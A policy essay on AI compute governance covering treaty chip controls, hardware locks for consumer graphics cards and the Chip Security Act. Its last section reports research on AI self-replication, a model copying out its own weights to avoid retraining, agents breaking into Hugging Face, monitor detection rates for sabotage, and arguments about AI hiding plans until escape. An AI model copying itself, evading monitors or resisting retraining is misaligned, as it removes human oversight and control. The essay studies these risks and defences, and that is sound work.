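Critics have also compared chip controls to a surveillance state. The blogger Scott Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He is defending a different proposal, "Plan A" from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Like MIRI's draft, Plan A would make chip factories and data centres register and accept inspections.

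Alexander compares this with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, keep records and admit inspectors. This is a nuisance, but it hasn't made the country a dictatorship. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about average regulation into the most heavily regulated 5% of industries. Most people would never deal with the inspectors, since a single H100 chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

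This is a fairly good answer for factories and large data centres, but MIRI's plan goes further. Officials would interview AI researchers, monitor the employment of those who had worked on restricted subjects and place auditors inside some organisations. The plan also suggests sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips. A developer seeking approval for a medium-sized training run would have to give inspectors access to all its code and data, though they couldn't take any of it away. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so the closest monitoring might affect few people, but it would be much more personal than an inspection of a medicine factory.

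The research ban would probably do more damage than the limit on chips. It covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips, and forbids people to publish or teach it. In the United States, that would raise the same free-speech questions as requiring a licence to publish model weights.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would miss out on useful AI. They would still permit research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, as long as it didn't advance general abilities. That line is hard to draw in advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on machine translation, which sounds like a particular application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold. Approving the project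 as harmless translation research would have been a large mistake, but blocking every project with such potential would have stopped a great deal of harmless work.

Scher and colleagues reply that limiting chips alone would fail, and the arithmetic for sixteen H100s supports them. That arithmetic doesn't show that a research ban would work, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop an idea, and inspectors would find them much harder to detect than a data centre.

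### Whether states would agree

The treaty needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, so an early agreement looks unlikely.

Friedman's objection to Plan A, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that even governments that feared the same disaster might disagree about who should be ahead when development stopped. The United States is least likely to accept the concessions that would attract China, and China would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

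MIRI's draft has a similar problem. MIRI says the treaty would give up America's technological lead. But it would also let companies keep using their existing models while banning new ones of that size, so Chinese leaders could complain that it made a temporary American lead permanent, a dispute that accurate chip counts would not settle.

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, only members could buy AI chips or run large clusters, which would give other countries an incentive to join. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. That is a useful precedent for inspection, but those treaties covered weapons the two governments already owned and controlled, while AI chips mostly belong to private companies, which would lose money.

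The draft is weakest at enforcing the rules against its two most powerful members. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, so at first either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each country could still use satellites and spies, and the draft allows any member with credible evidence to take "protective actions", which would normally begin with sanctions but could extend to sabotage and military strikes. Such threats might deter a small country, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to bomb another's data centres over a training run, and doing so would probably not make the world safer.

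A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite this case and suggest stronger safeguards, such as hardware locks that need approval from several countries.

### Who would hold the hardware

If nearly all AI chips are in monitored sites, whoever controls those sites has power over everyone who depends on AI. A government could cut off an opposition party or a newspaper that criticises it, and a cloud company could favour its own products over a customer's. The two members of the Executive Council could also use their vetoes to put pressure on other countries. Macron's complaint that the United States can "turn off the switch" would then apply to hardware as well as models, and China would share that power.

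Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the system, but argue that the present race is worse because whoever first built a superintelligence that obeyed orders might gain unrivalled power. They think one to ten people might control it. This is a strong argument if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it. If it is decades away, the treaty would concentrate power now to prevent a danger that is still hypothetical.

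However, a few companies already own most of the computing power, and someone with sixteen H100s can't compete with them today. The cap on training would even remove one of their advantages. An owner of 100,000 chips could still serve far more customers, but could no longer use the chips to build a better model than everyone else.

The companies that are ahead when the treaty begins would gain more from its limit on training compute. They could keep selling models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, while a newcomer could not legally use that much compute to train one. Unless algorithms improved a great deal, which the treaty also tries to prevent, the newcomer could compete only by using somebody else's model. Existing open-weight models would limit this advantage, so people who worry about concentrated power have a reason to want those models to stay in circulation.

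Governments could reduce the danger by requiring cloud companies to serve all lawful customers on equal terms, and by giving more countries a seat on the council. Plan A would go further by making AI companies publish their algorithms, so that any firm with similar computing power could build a comparable model. Alexander likes the aim but worries that a government might adopt the restrictions and leave out the parts that spread power. MIRI could not easily copy the idea, because published algorithms would also help anyone trying to train a dangerous model on sixteen unmonitored chips.

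## Personal computers and graphics cards: exempt, lock or restrict

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, and few households own even one. Most households own gaming PCs, laptops or phones, none of which can train a frontier model. But these devices can run smaller models offline, where no provider can cut off access. Governments could exempt this hardware, require locks in new chips, or restrict what people can buy.

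### What home hardware can run

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It measured the lag in four ways:

| Measure | What it captures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
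| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes both tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. A single test can also be misleading. In Epoch's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond in August 2025, about the same as the 60% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the previous October. But on MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, compared with 77% for Claude.

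Memory is the main limit on what a card can run. Epoch assumes that a model compressed to about four bits per parameter takes up 0.54 bytes for each one. For a model with 40 billion parameters:

40 × 10^9 parameters × 0.54 bytes = 21.6 GB

The model also needs about 7 GB to keep track of a conversation of moderate length, and the software needs about 2 GB. The total is roughly 31 GB, which just fits in the RTX 5090's 32 GB. A model that reasons at length before answering can need 16 GB for the conversation, which limits it to about 25 billion parameters on this card. Kimi K3 would need about 50 of these cards for its weights alone.

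The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what laptops and phones can run. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus has 15 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 8 GB. It could fit on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, though it would run more slowly than on a gaming card. In April 2025 it scored 69% on GPQA-Diamond, higher than any model in Epoch's data from before December 2024. Hunyuan 4B's weights take up only 2.3 GB, small enough for many recent phones.

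*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) describes how Apple, Google and Microsoft now build local models, or the tools to run them, into their operating systems. As a result, many people will have a local model without looking for one. The companies can change these built-in models through system updates, but not models that owners downloaded from elsewhere.

Epoch's figures are more than a year old, but since then the best open-weight models of any size have stayed only a few months behind the best closed ones. If the lag for gaming cards has also held, a card can now run models about as good as the best available at some point between December 2025 and June 2026. At the same lag, a model that matched Claude Mythos 5's general ability would run on a gaming card by about June 2027.

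### Why size limits miss it

The limits in MIRI's treaty and China's draft export rules mostly apply to large clusters, large training runs or very large models. A gaming PC usually has one graphics card, and its owner would need 40 RTX 5090s to reach the 1,280 GB of chip memory that the treaty allows. Running a finished model involves no training, so limits on training runs don't apply to it.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a company could also train a "teacher" model above a regulatory threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. The smaller model could then run on home computers without counting as a large one.

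A government could lower its thresholds to cover home hardware. But Ansari cites a warning that limits tight enough to stop attacks using miniature AI systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

### Exempting consumer chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think governments could probably exempt consumer chips altogether. Their paper is mainly about data centres. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a second processor sealed into a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip has done, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules.

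Aarne and Petrie concede that gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips for AI work, and may be better value. They would therefore exempt the cards only if governments make reasonable efforts to limit their use in large-scale computing and prevent stockpiling. They expect this to be manageable. Inspectors or intelligence agencies would probably notice a company filling a data centre with gaming cards, and a buyer who took a large share of the world's supply would be conspicuous. Governments could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers.

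For owners, this is the cheapest option. They would lose no privacy, could repair and resell their cards freely, and could keep working offline.

The condition may get harder to enforce. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using computers on different continents. Those models are far from the frontier, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up as the frontier advances. If it can, somebody could spread a stockpile across many buildings.

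Aarne and Petrie's argument about running models is weaker. They accept that criminals could use consumer cards for inference and small amounts of further training, but they expect this to do little harm because flexHEGs in data centres would help stop criminals from getting the weights of powerful models. This doesn't work if the developer publishes the weights. The safety of exempting home hardware therefore depends on the most dangerous model that people can download and run on it, so decisions about which weights to publish probably matter more here than any rule about graphics cards.

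Aarne and Petrie also consider the possibility that small amounts of computing power turn out to be a serious threat. Even then, they would not restrict consumer cards, because governments could not practically recall the ones already sold and criminals could use those. They would instead rely on police and intelligence agencies, helped by AI. Their case against restriction is convincing for the next few years, but old cards eventually break, so a restriction that did little in its first five years might do more in the next five.

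### Locks inside the chip

Engineers have designed most hardware locks for data-centre chips, but similar ones could in principle go into gaming cards.

#### Reporting a location

Chips can report their location without GPS, which is fairly easy to fake. The most developed method relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
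2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.
4. Several landmarks compare their times to narrow down where the chip is.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years.

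Location checks could reveal that somebody had smuggled a shipment of cards abroad, but they would not detect or prevent misuse by an owner in a permitted country. The operator of the landmarks would also learn roughly where each computer was and when it was on, though website operators can already guess much of this from an internet address.

A graphics card in an offline computer can't respond to a location check. If officials accept a missing response, a smuggler can evade the check by unplugging the network cable. But if the card stops working when it can't confirm its location, people with unreliable connections lose the use of a product they paid for.

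#### Permitting only listed connections

A lock could also limit which chips work together. The manufacturer or a regulator would give each chip a list of approved chips. When two chips connected, each would check the other's identity. Listed chips could exchange data at full speed, and all other connections would be slow. One proposal Ansari describes would limit unlisted chips to one gigabyte per second.

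This would help enforce Aarne and Petrie's condition, because a gaming card with an empty list could still run games and small models but would work poorly in a large cluster. It wouldn't stop anyone from running a model that fits on one card. Owners would lose little privacy and could stay offline, but a hobbyist with two linked cards might need permission to replace a broken one.

The proposed limit may also be too high. One gigabyte per second is eight times as fast as a one-gigabit home connection. The startups that Ansari mentions trained their models at ordinary internet speeds, so someone using their methods could stay below the limit.

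#### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission is the nearest thing to a recall switch for a graphics card. In a design by Petrie that Ansari summarises, a chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip can't work without:

1. Each block starts with a usage allowance, which falls as the chip works.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the block generates a random number and requests a new licence.
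3. The licensing authority signs a licence containing that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the signature and tops up the allowance.
5. If no valid licence arrives, the block shuts off its circuitry and the chip stops working.

Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. In a gentler version from RAND, a research organisation, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already used a somewhat similar mechanism to sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

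The authority could disable a stolen shipment of cards by refusing to renew their licences. Disabling a dangerous downloaded model would be harder, because this kind of licence covers the whole card and doesn't show what the card is running. Officials would have to find out who was using the model, or else also disable cards that people use for games, video editing and medical imaging.

This lock would also burden owners more than any other. A card would stop working if its owner stayed offline too long. If the licensing authority closed or its servers failed, working computers would stop, as Moxie robots did when Embodied ran out of money. Used cards would be worth less if buyers couldn't be sure of getting the next licence.

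#### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose a less drastic penalty than a complete shutdown. They argue that a shutdown disrupts harmless work on the same chip, and that officials will often be unsure how dangerous an AI is. Their method restricts the chip's access to its own fast memory, which language models use heavily.

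They simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, running parts of several language models. Shrinking the chip's L2 cache, a fast memory, to an eighth of its size cut the speed at which it read a prompt by 80%, but hardly affected how fast it wrote the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing but hardly affected the reading. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

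An 80% cut makes a one-hour task take five hours. That could give defenders more time to respond to an AI attacking a network. It would hardly hinder somebody who wanted instructions for making a poison, since the answer would arrive only a minute or two later. Owners would keep a working computer, which makes the cut easier to accept than an off-switch. However, the simulation doesn't show how much a gaming card would slow down in a game.

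Somebody also has to decide when to slow a chip. Ma and Forzani leave this question to other researchers but suggest either a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority. A detector could work offline but might misjudge harmless work, while a command would need a connection.

### How soon locks could work

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. The ratings for these locks are not encouraging:

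| Lock | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Off-switches and expiring licences | Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes |
| Connection limits inside the chip | Speculative | No clear way to build them |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That estimate is for AI chips, which data centres replace fairly often. Households may keep their computers for longer.

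Until then, most home cards would have no lock. A manufacturer might add a location check to some existing cards through a software update, but owners could avoid it by keeping the old software. Unlocked cards would probably also sell for more second-hand.

Attackers would have physical possession of the locked cards, which makes secure design much harder. Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, a protected area in Intel processors, and that the H100's security features don't protect it from physical attack. Editing chips one at a time with laboratory equipment is slow and expensive, so even a government would struggle to unlock thousands. A software flaw is more worrying, because once one person finds it, everyone else can download the method.

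Ansari argues that locks can work without being unbreakable if they make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave evidence when a government tampers with its own chips. International nuclear inspectors work on a similar principle. This approach is sensible for data centres, which inspectors can visit, but evidence of tampering is of little use inside a home PC. A government would have to search homes or accept that it would rarely discover the tampering.

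Remote switches would also give the few countries that produce advanced chips the kind of power that Macron objected to. Ansari considers remote disablement speculative for this reason, regardless of technical progress. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip might help, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Restricting what people can buy

A government could make owners register powerful graphics cards. A register would help officials spot stockpiles, and owners could still make repairs and work offline. But registration would not stop a card from running a dangerous model. Ansari also cites a warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a register of chips. Owners of existing cards would have to come forward themselves, and the people officials most wanted to find would be the least likely to do so.

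Limits on sales would do more to reduce the supply. The strictest limit would ban the sale of powerful AI chips to consumers, while a milder one might cap a card's memory. Under Epoch's assumptions, cutting the memory from 32 GB to 16 GB would reduce the largest model that fits from about 40 billion parameters to about 12 billion, because the conversation and software would still take up 9 GB.

Better small models would soon undo much of that reduction. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model with about 32 billion parameters that scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. Four months later, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61% and 74%. If those scores reflect real ability, a cap that ruled out the larger model would have delayed that level of ability by about four months. The same progress makes cards more capable after they are sold, because owners can download better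 models. People could also get around the cap, as with the treaty's memory limit, by moving part of a model into ordinary computer memory.

Closed devices, such as game consoles, may be a better long-term option. Consoles contain powerful chips, but their manufacturers make it hard to run unapproved software. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on general-purpose capabilities or fast networking to encourage companies to sell more consumer chips in closed devices. Most people could still play games, and those who needed an open computer could pay extra for one.

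A lock would make casual users less likely to run an unapproved model, and it would work without an internet connection. However, the manufacturer would decide what owners could run, and could make repairs difficult by approving only its own parts. Students and amateur programmers might suffer most, since many learn on the family computer. A criminal could get around the lock by paying the tax or buying an old PC.

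None of these restrictions seems worthwhile for the models that fit on a gaming card today, because they would burden many people and a criminal could easily use an older card. A much more dangerous small model would strengthen the case, but a restriction adopted after its release would be too late to affect the cards already in use.

### Location checks in Congress

American legislators are close to requiring location checks or similar safeguards for some AI chips, but not for home computers. Their bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to prevent smuggling to China, not to keep humans in control of AI. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants confidence that exported chips won't "end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March, according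 to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

House and Senate leaders have since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator they needed, gave his approval on 3 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

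A June version of the act gives the commerce secretary several ways to check that nobody has diverted an exported chip. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists regular audits at the customer's site, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks using landmark servers. The secretary can choose different methods for different regions and customers, so the act may not lead to location reporting everywhere.

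Chip makers objected even to this. In March their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Nvidia has since undercut the trade group's claim that tracking might be infeasible. On 30 November it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are, Eastland reports.

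The June text says that nothing in the act directs the secretary to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs hardware changes. It also excludes chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for data centres. If the final version keeps these limits, a gaming card will need no location check wherever its owner lives. The Senate Banking Committee's text of the GAIN AI bill, an earlier attempt to control chip exports, made the same exception for chips not meant for data centres.

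Even for data-centre chips, the checks may not start for some time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the version that the House committee approved with the original bill of May 2025. The committee's version extends the deadline for requiring a security mechanism from 180 days to one year, which would mean December 2027 if the bill becomes law this month. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, and the secretary could decide not to require them at all. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the audits are "periodic", because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its smuggled chips first.

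## Stopping an AI that has copied itself to many computers

A recall would be even harder if an AI could break into other people's computers, install itself there and keep copying itself. Switching off the original would not stop the copies. Restrictions on home computers deal with people who choose to run a dangerous model, but most of these owners wouldn't know they had one, so a recall letter would be useless.

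### What the tests have found

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of tests for four abilities an AI needs to copy itself: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up a working copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of copying themselves, but they succeeded at many of the individual tasks involved.

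An AI that can copy itself won't necessarily try to. Success rates on simplified copying tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have provoked attempts. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents suggesting that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% of control trials.

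A person could also order a model to spread. Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, gave models this order in tests on deliberately vulnerable computers. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they tried to install copies of an open-weight Qwen model instead. In runs where the model did not refuse, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. One small Qwen model copied itself in 33% of its attempts, and in a separate run it moved through three more computers without human help.

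Those computers lacked the defences that companies normally use, and the researchers told the models which ones to attack. Each computer also needed a powerful AI chip, which few machines reachable from the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that a real loss of control would require an AI to combine several abilities over a long period, which systems at the time could not do. Palisade's longest chain took under three hours on computers prepared for it, so it doesn't refute this claim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed conflict. That rating describes the quality of the evidence,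 not how likely replication is, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Palisade measured. Better evidence may be hard to get because no responsible researcher would release such a system as an experiment.

### How fast it could spread through household devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported two experiments involving cheaper hardware. In the first, it ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, about a word every three seconds. In the second, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 set up a much smaller model on all eight devices of a simulated network in four trials out of five, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate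 server, so turning off that server would have stopped the spread. No model small enough for household devices could complete these steps alone.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's projection that small models will be able to do this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That is weeks away, but the projection relies on a general measure of ability, and a model could improve on that measure without becoming reliable at copying itself.

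Even then, the spread would be slow. Anthropic estimates that the 26-billion-parameter model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a new copy on such TV boxes. Kimwolf, a network of devices hijacked by criminals, had more than two million devices at its peak. A network that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined capacity of about 40 H100-equivalents, or one H100 for every 50,000 or so TV boxes.

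Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take an AI about 6,300 years of work, even with a smaller model that needs only 28 hours per device, but the copies would share that work. If every copy of the larger model made another in 71 to 150 hours and nobody removed any, one copy would become 131,072 after 17 doublings, in about 50 to 106 days. The real spread would be slower because some attempts would fail and vulnerable devices would become harder to find.

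Whether the number of copies grows also depends on how quickly people remove them:

New copies made by each copy = average time a copy survives ÷ average time needed to make another

The number of copies falls if each copy makes fewer than one new copy, on average, before it is removed. At the speeds Anthropic estimates, defenders could achieve this by removing each copy within about three to six days on average. But Palisade's copies took only 30 to 60 minutes to make. Companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite, and many households would never notice one.

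NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* quotes Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, who says people would have to interrupt all the copies at once, "device by device by device". He is probably right about copies that spread within an hour. If they spread slowly, defenders could keep their numbers low by steadily removing them, though a few surviving copies could start the spread again once defenders relaxed.

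### Reasons for doubt

In a post quoted by Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, called Anthropic's work interesting engineering but not evidence that AI worms can spread in the real world. He noted that the simulated network was deliberately unprotected and that the capable model ran elsewhere. His description is fair, since the experiments never combined the two abilities in one small model. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes another research prototype that does run its model on the computers it infects, but that prototype uses their graphics chips, which a TV box can't match.

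Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Mythos can't feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too much hardware. Kimi K3 would fill about 20 H100s, and the owner of a cluster that size would probably notice if someone else were using it.

Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. Both points seem right, so a law firm might notice an AI copying itself that an AI laboratory would miss. Hardly anyone monitors a home network, but an internet provider could probably spot thousands of infected devices exchanging large files.

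Varun Chandrasekaran, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks the biggest current threat is people using AI to improve their hacking, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices*. This makes it less likely that a self-copying AI would start spreading on its own, but a worm released by a criminal could be just as hard to remove.

These doubts mostly concern present systems. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it had escaped, perhaps as smaller copies on stolen computers. If so, the clumsy behaviour of today's models is a poor guide to how easily people would detect such an AI. But the argument assumes an AI far more capable than any that researchers have tested for self-copying.

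### Kill switches that work before an escape

AI companies are trying to stop dangerous systems before they get out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, describes several efforts:

- OpenAI uses an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.
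- Anthropic has concentrated on whether its monitors can detect sabotage at all. It ran ten monitoring trials on 40 simulated attacks. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and 20 of them never.
- Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs for its work.

Each of these depends on machines or accounts that somebody still controls. Salesforce's switch could keep a rogue agent out of a customer's data, but it couldn't turn off a copy running on a stolen computer. Axios also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that need a valid licence to run, much like the expiring permissions proposed for graphics cards. Such a lock could stop a copy on a stolen computer, but only if the computer's chip had one. Researchers don't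 yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, now stalled in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut off AI systems when necessary, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). In September, Governor Newsom told a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for California, about two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one. But in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, calls a universal switch nearly impossible and compares it to shutting down the internet globally.

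### RAND's study of last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways to fight an AI that is spreading worldwide and threatens an imminent catastrophe. One is for a government to shut down the internet. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

| Option | Mechanism | Expected reach | Collateral damage | RAND's judgement |
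|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics on the ground | Strong effects over about 100,000 km² per explosion | Severe harm to power, communications and computing; possible nuclear war | May not be viable |
| Internet shutdown | Officials disable routing or the address system, or disconnect major hubs | Potentially global, but incomplete | Disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services | Very difficult; would contain the AI but not remove it |
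| AI sent to counter it | Programs spread after the rogue AI and starve or delete it | Wherever the rogue AI has spread, in theory | Less than the other two, unless the programs also escape control | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

#### Electromagnetic pulse

The pulse creates high voltages in wires and circuits. The Earth has about 150 million km² of land, so strong effects over a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions:

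150,000,000 km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

Nobody can predict how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse's field tenfold, and large data centres may be built in ways that protect them well. The pulse might therefore spare the computers running the AI but cripple the power grid, which could also stop the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. If officials knew which data centres held the AI, they could cut the electricity to them with far less damage.

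#### Internet shutdown

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. In one, the large companies that carry traffic between networks would stop telling other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies, and most are probably foreign.

The second target is the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them American, which makes it the easier one to shut down. About a day after a shutdown, most people would be unable to find websites by name, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

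Physically disconnecting networks would be harder for the AI to evade, but the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

An internet shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to coordinate their removal without the internet. It would also block the remote updates that device makers might need to remove the copies.

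#### AI against AI

One kind of counter-AI, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto infected computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. The defenders could run hunter/killer AI in large data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power.

But restrictions that keep a hunter under human control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. A government that released a hunter or vermin might then have two self-spreading programs to recall, its own and the rogue AI. Vermeer suggests building an off switch into the vermin but warns that the rogue AI might find and use it.

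#### What follows from the study

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be effective, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is essential. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to data centres, but thinks they are likely to be critical. Vermeer also assumes that the AI can survive without people to maintain it. The conclusion about existing tools therefore doesn't extend to a slow worm on TV boxes, which ordinary security patches and internet providers might contain.

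### Whether this justifies limits on distribution

If nobody can reliably remove a self-copying AI, governments have a good reason to prepare before one exists. They could decide who may disconnect a network or a data centre, and make sure that hospitals can work offline. They can also rehearse their response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such preparation costs fairly little, and much of it would also help against ordinary computer worms.

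The argument for limiting what people can own is weaker. It depends partly on how likely a self-copying AI is, which nobody can estimate well, and on how much harm it would do. Barnett points out that some of these AIs might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm.

The difficulty of stopping a self-copying AI also depends on how many machines could run it. A government can reduce that number by requiring better security, without taking away anyone's device. Anthropic's researchers want people to harden their systems but also to prepare for a world where self-copying AIs are "here to stay", according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. The researchers expect household devices to become more powerful and the necessary models to become smaller, so the number of suitable machines will probably grow. If TV boxes became 100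 times faster, a fleet of two million would have the capacity of 4,000 H100s instead of 40.

For now, a model that can spread reliably needs hardware that few households own, so limits on home devices would do little to stop it. Officials could cut it off more easily if they knew where the large clusters were. The case for limiting home devices would be much stronger if a small model were both dangerous and good at copying itself.

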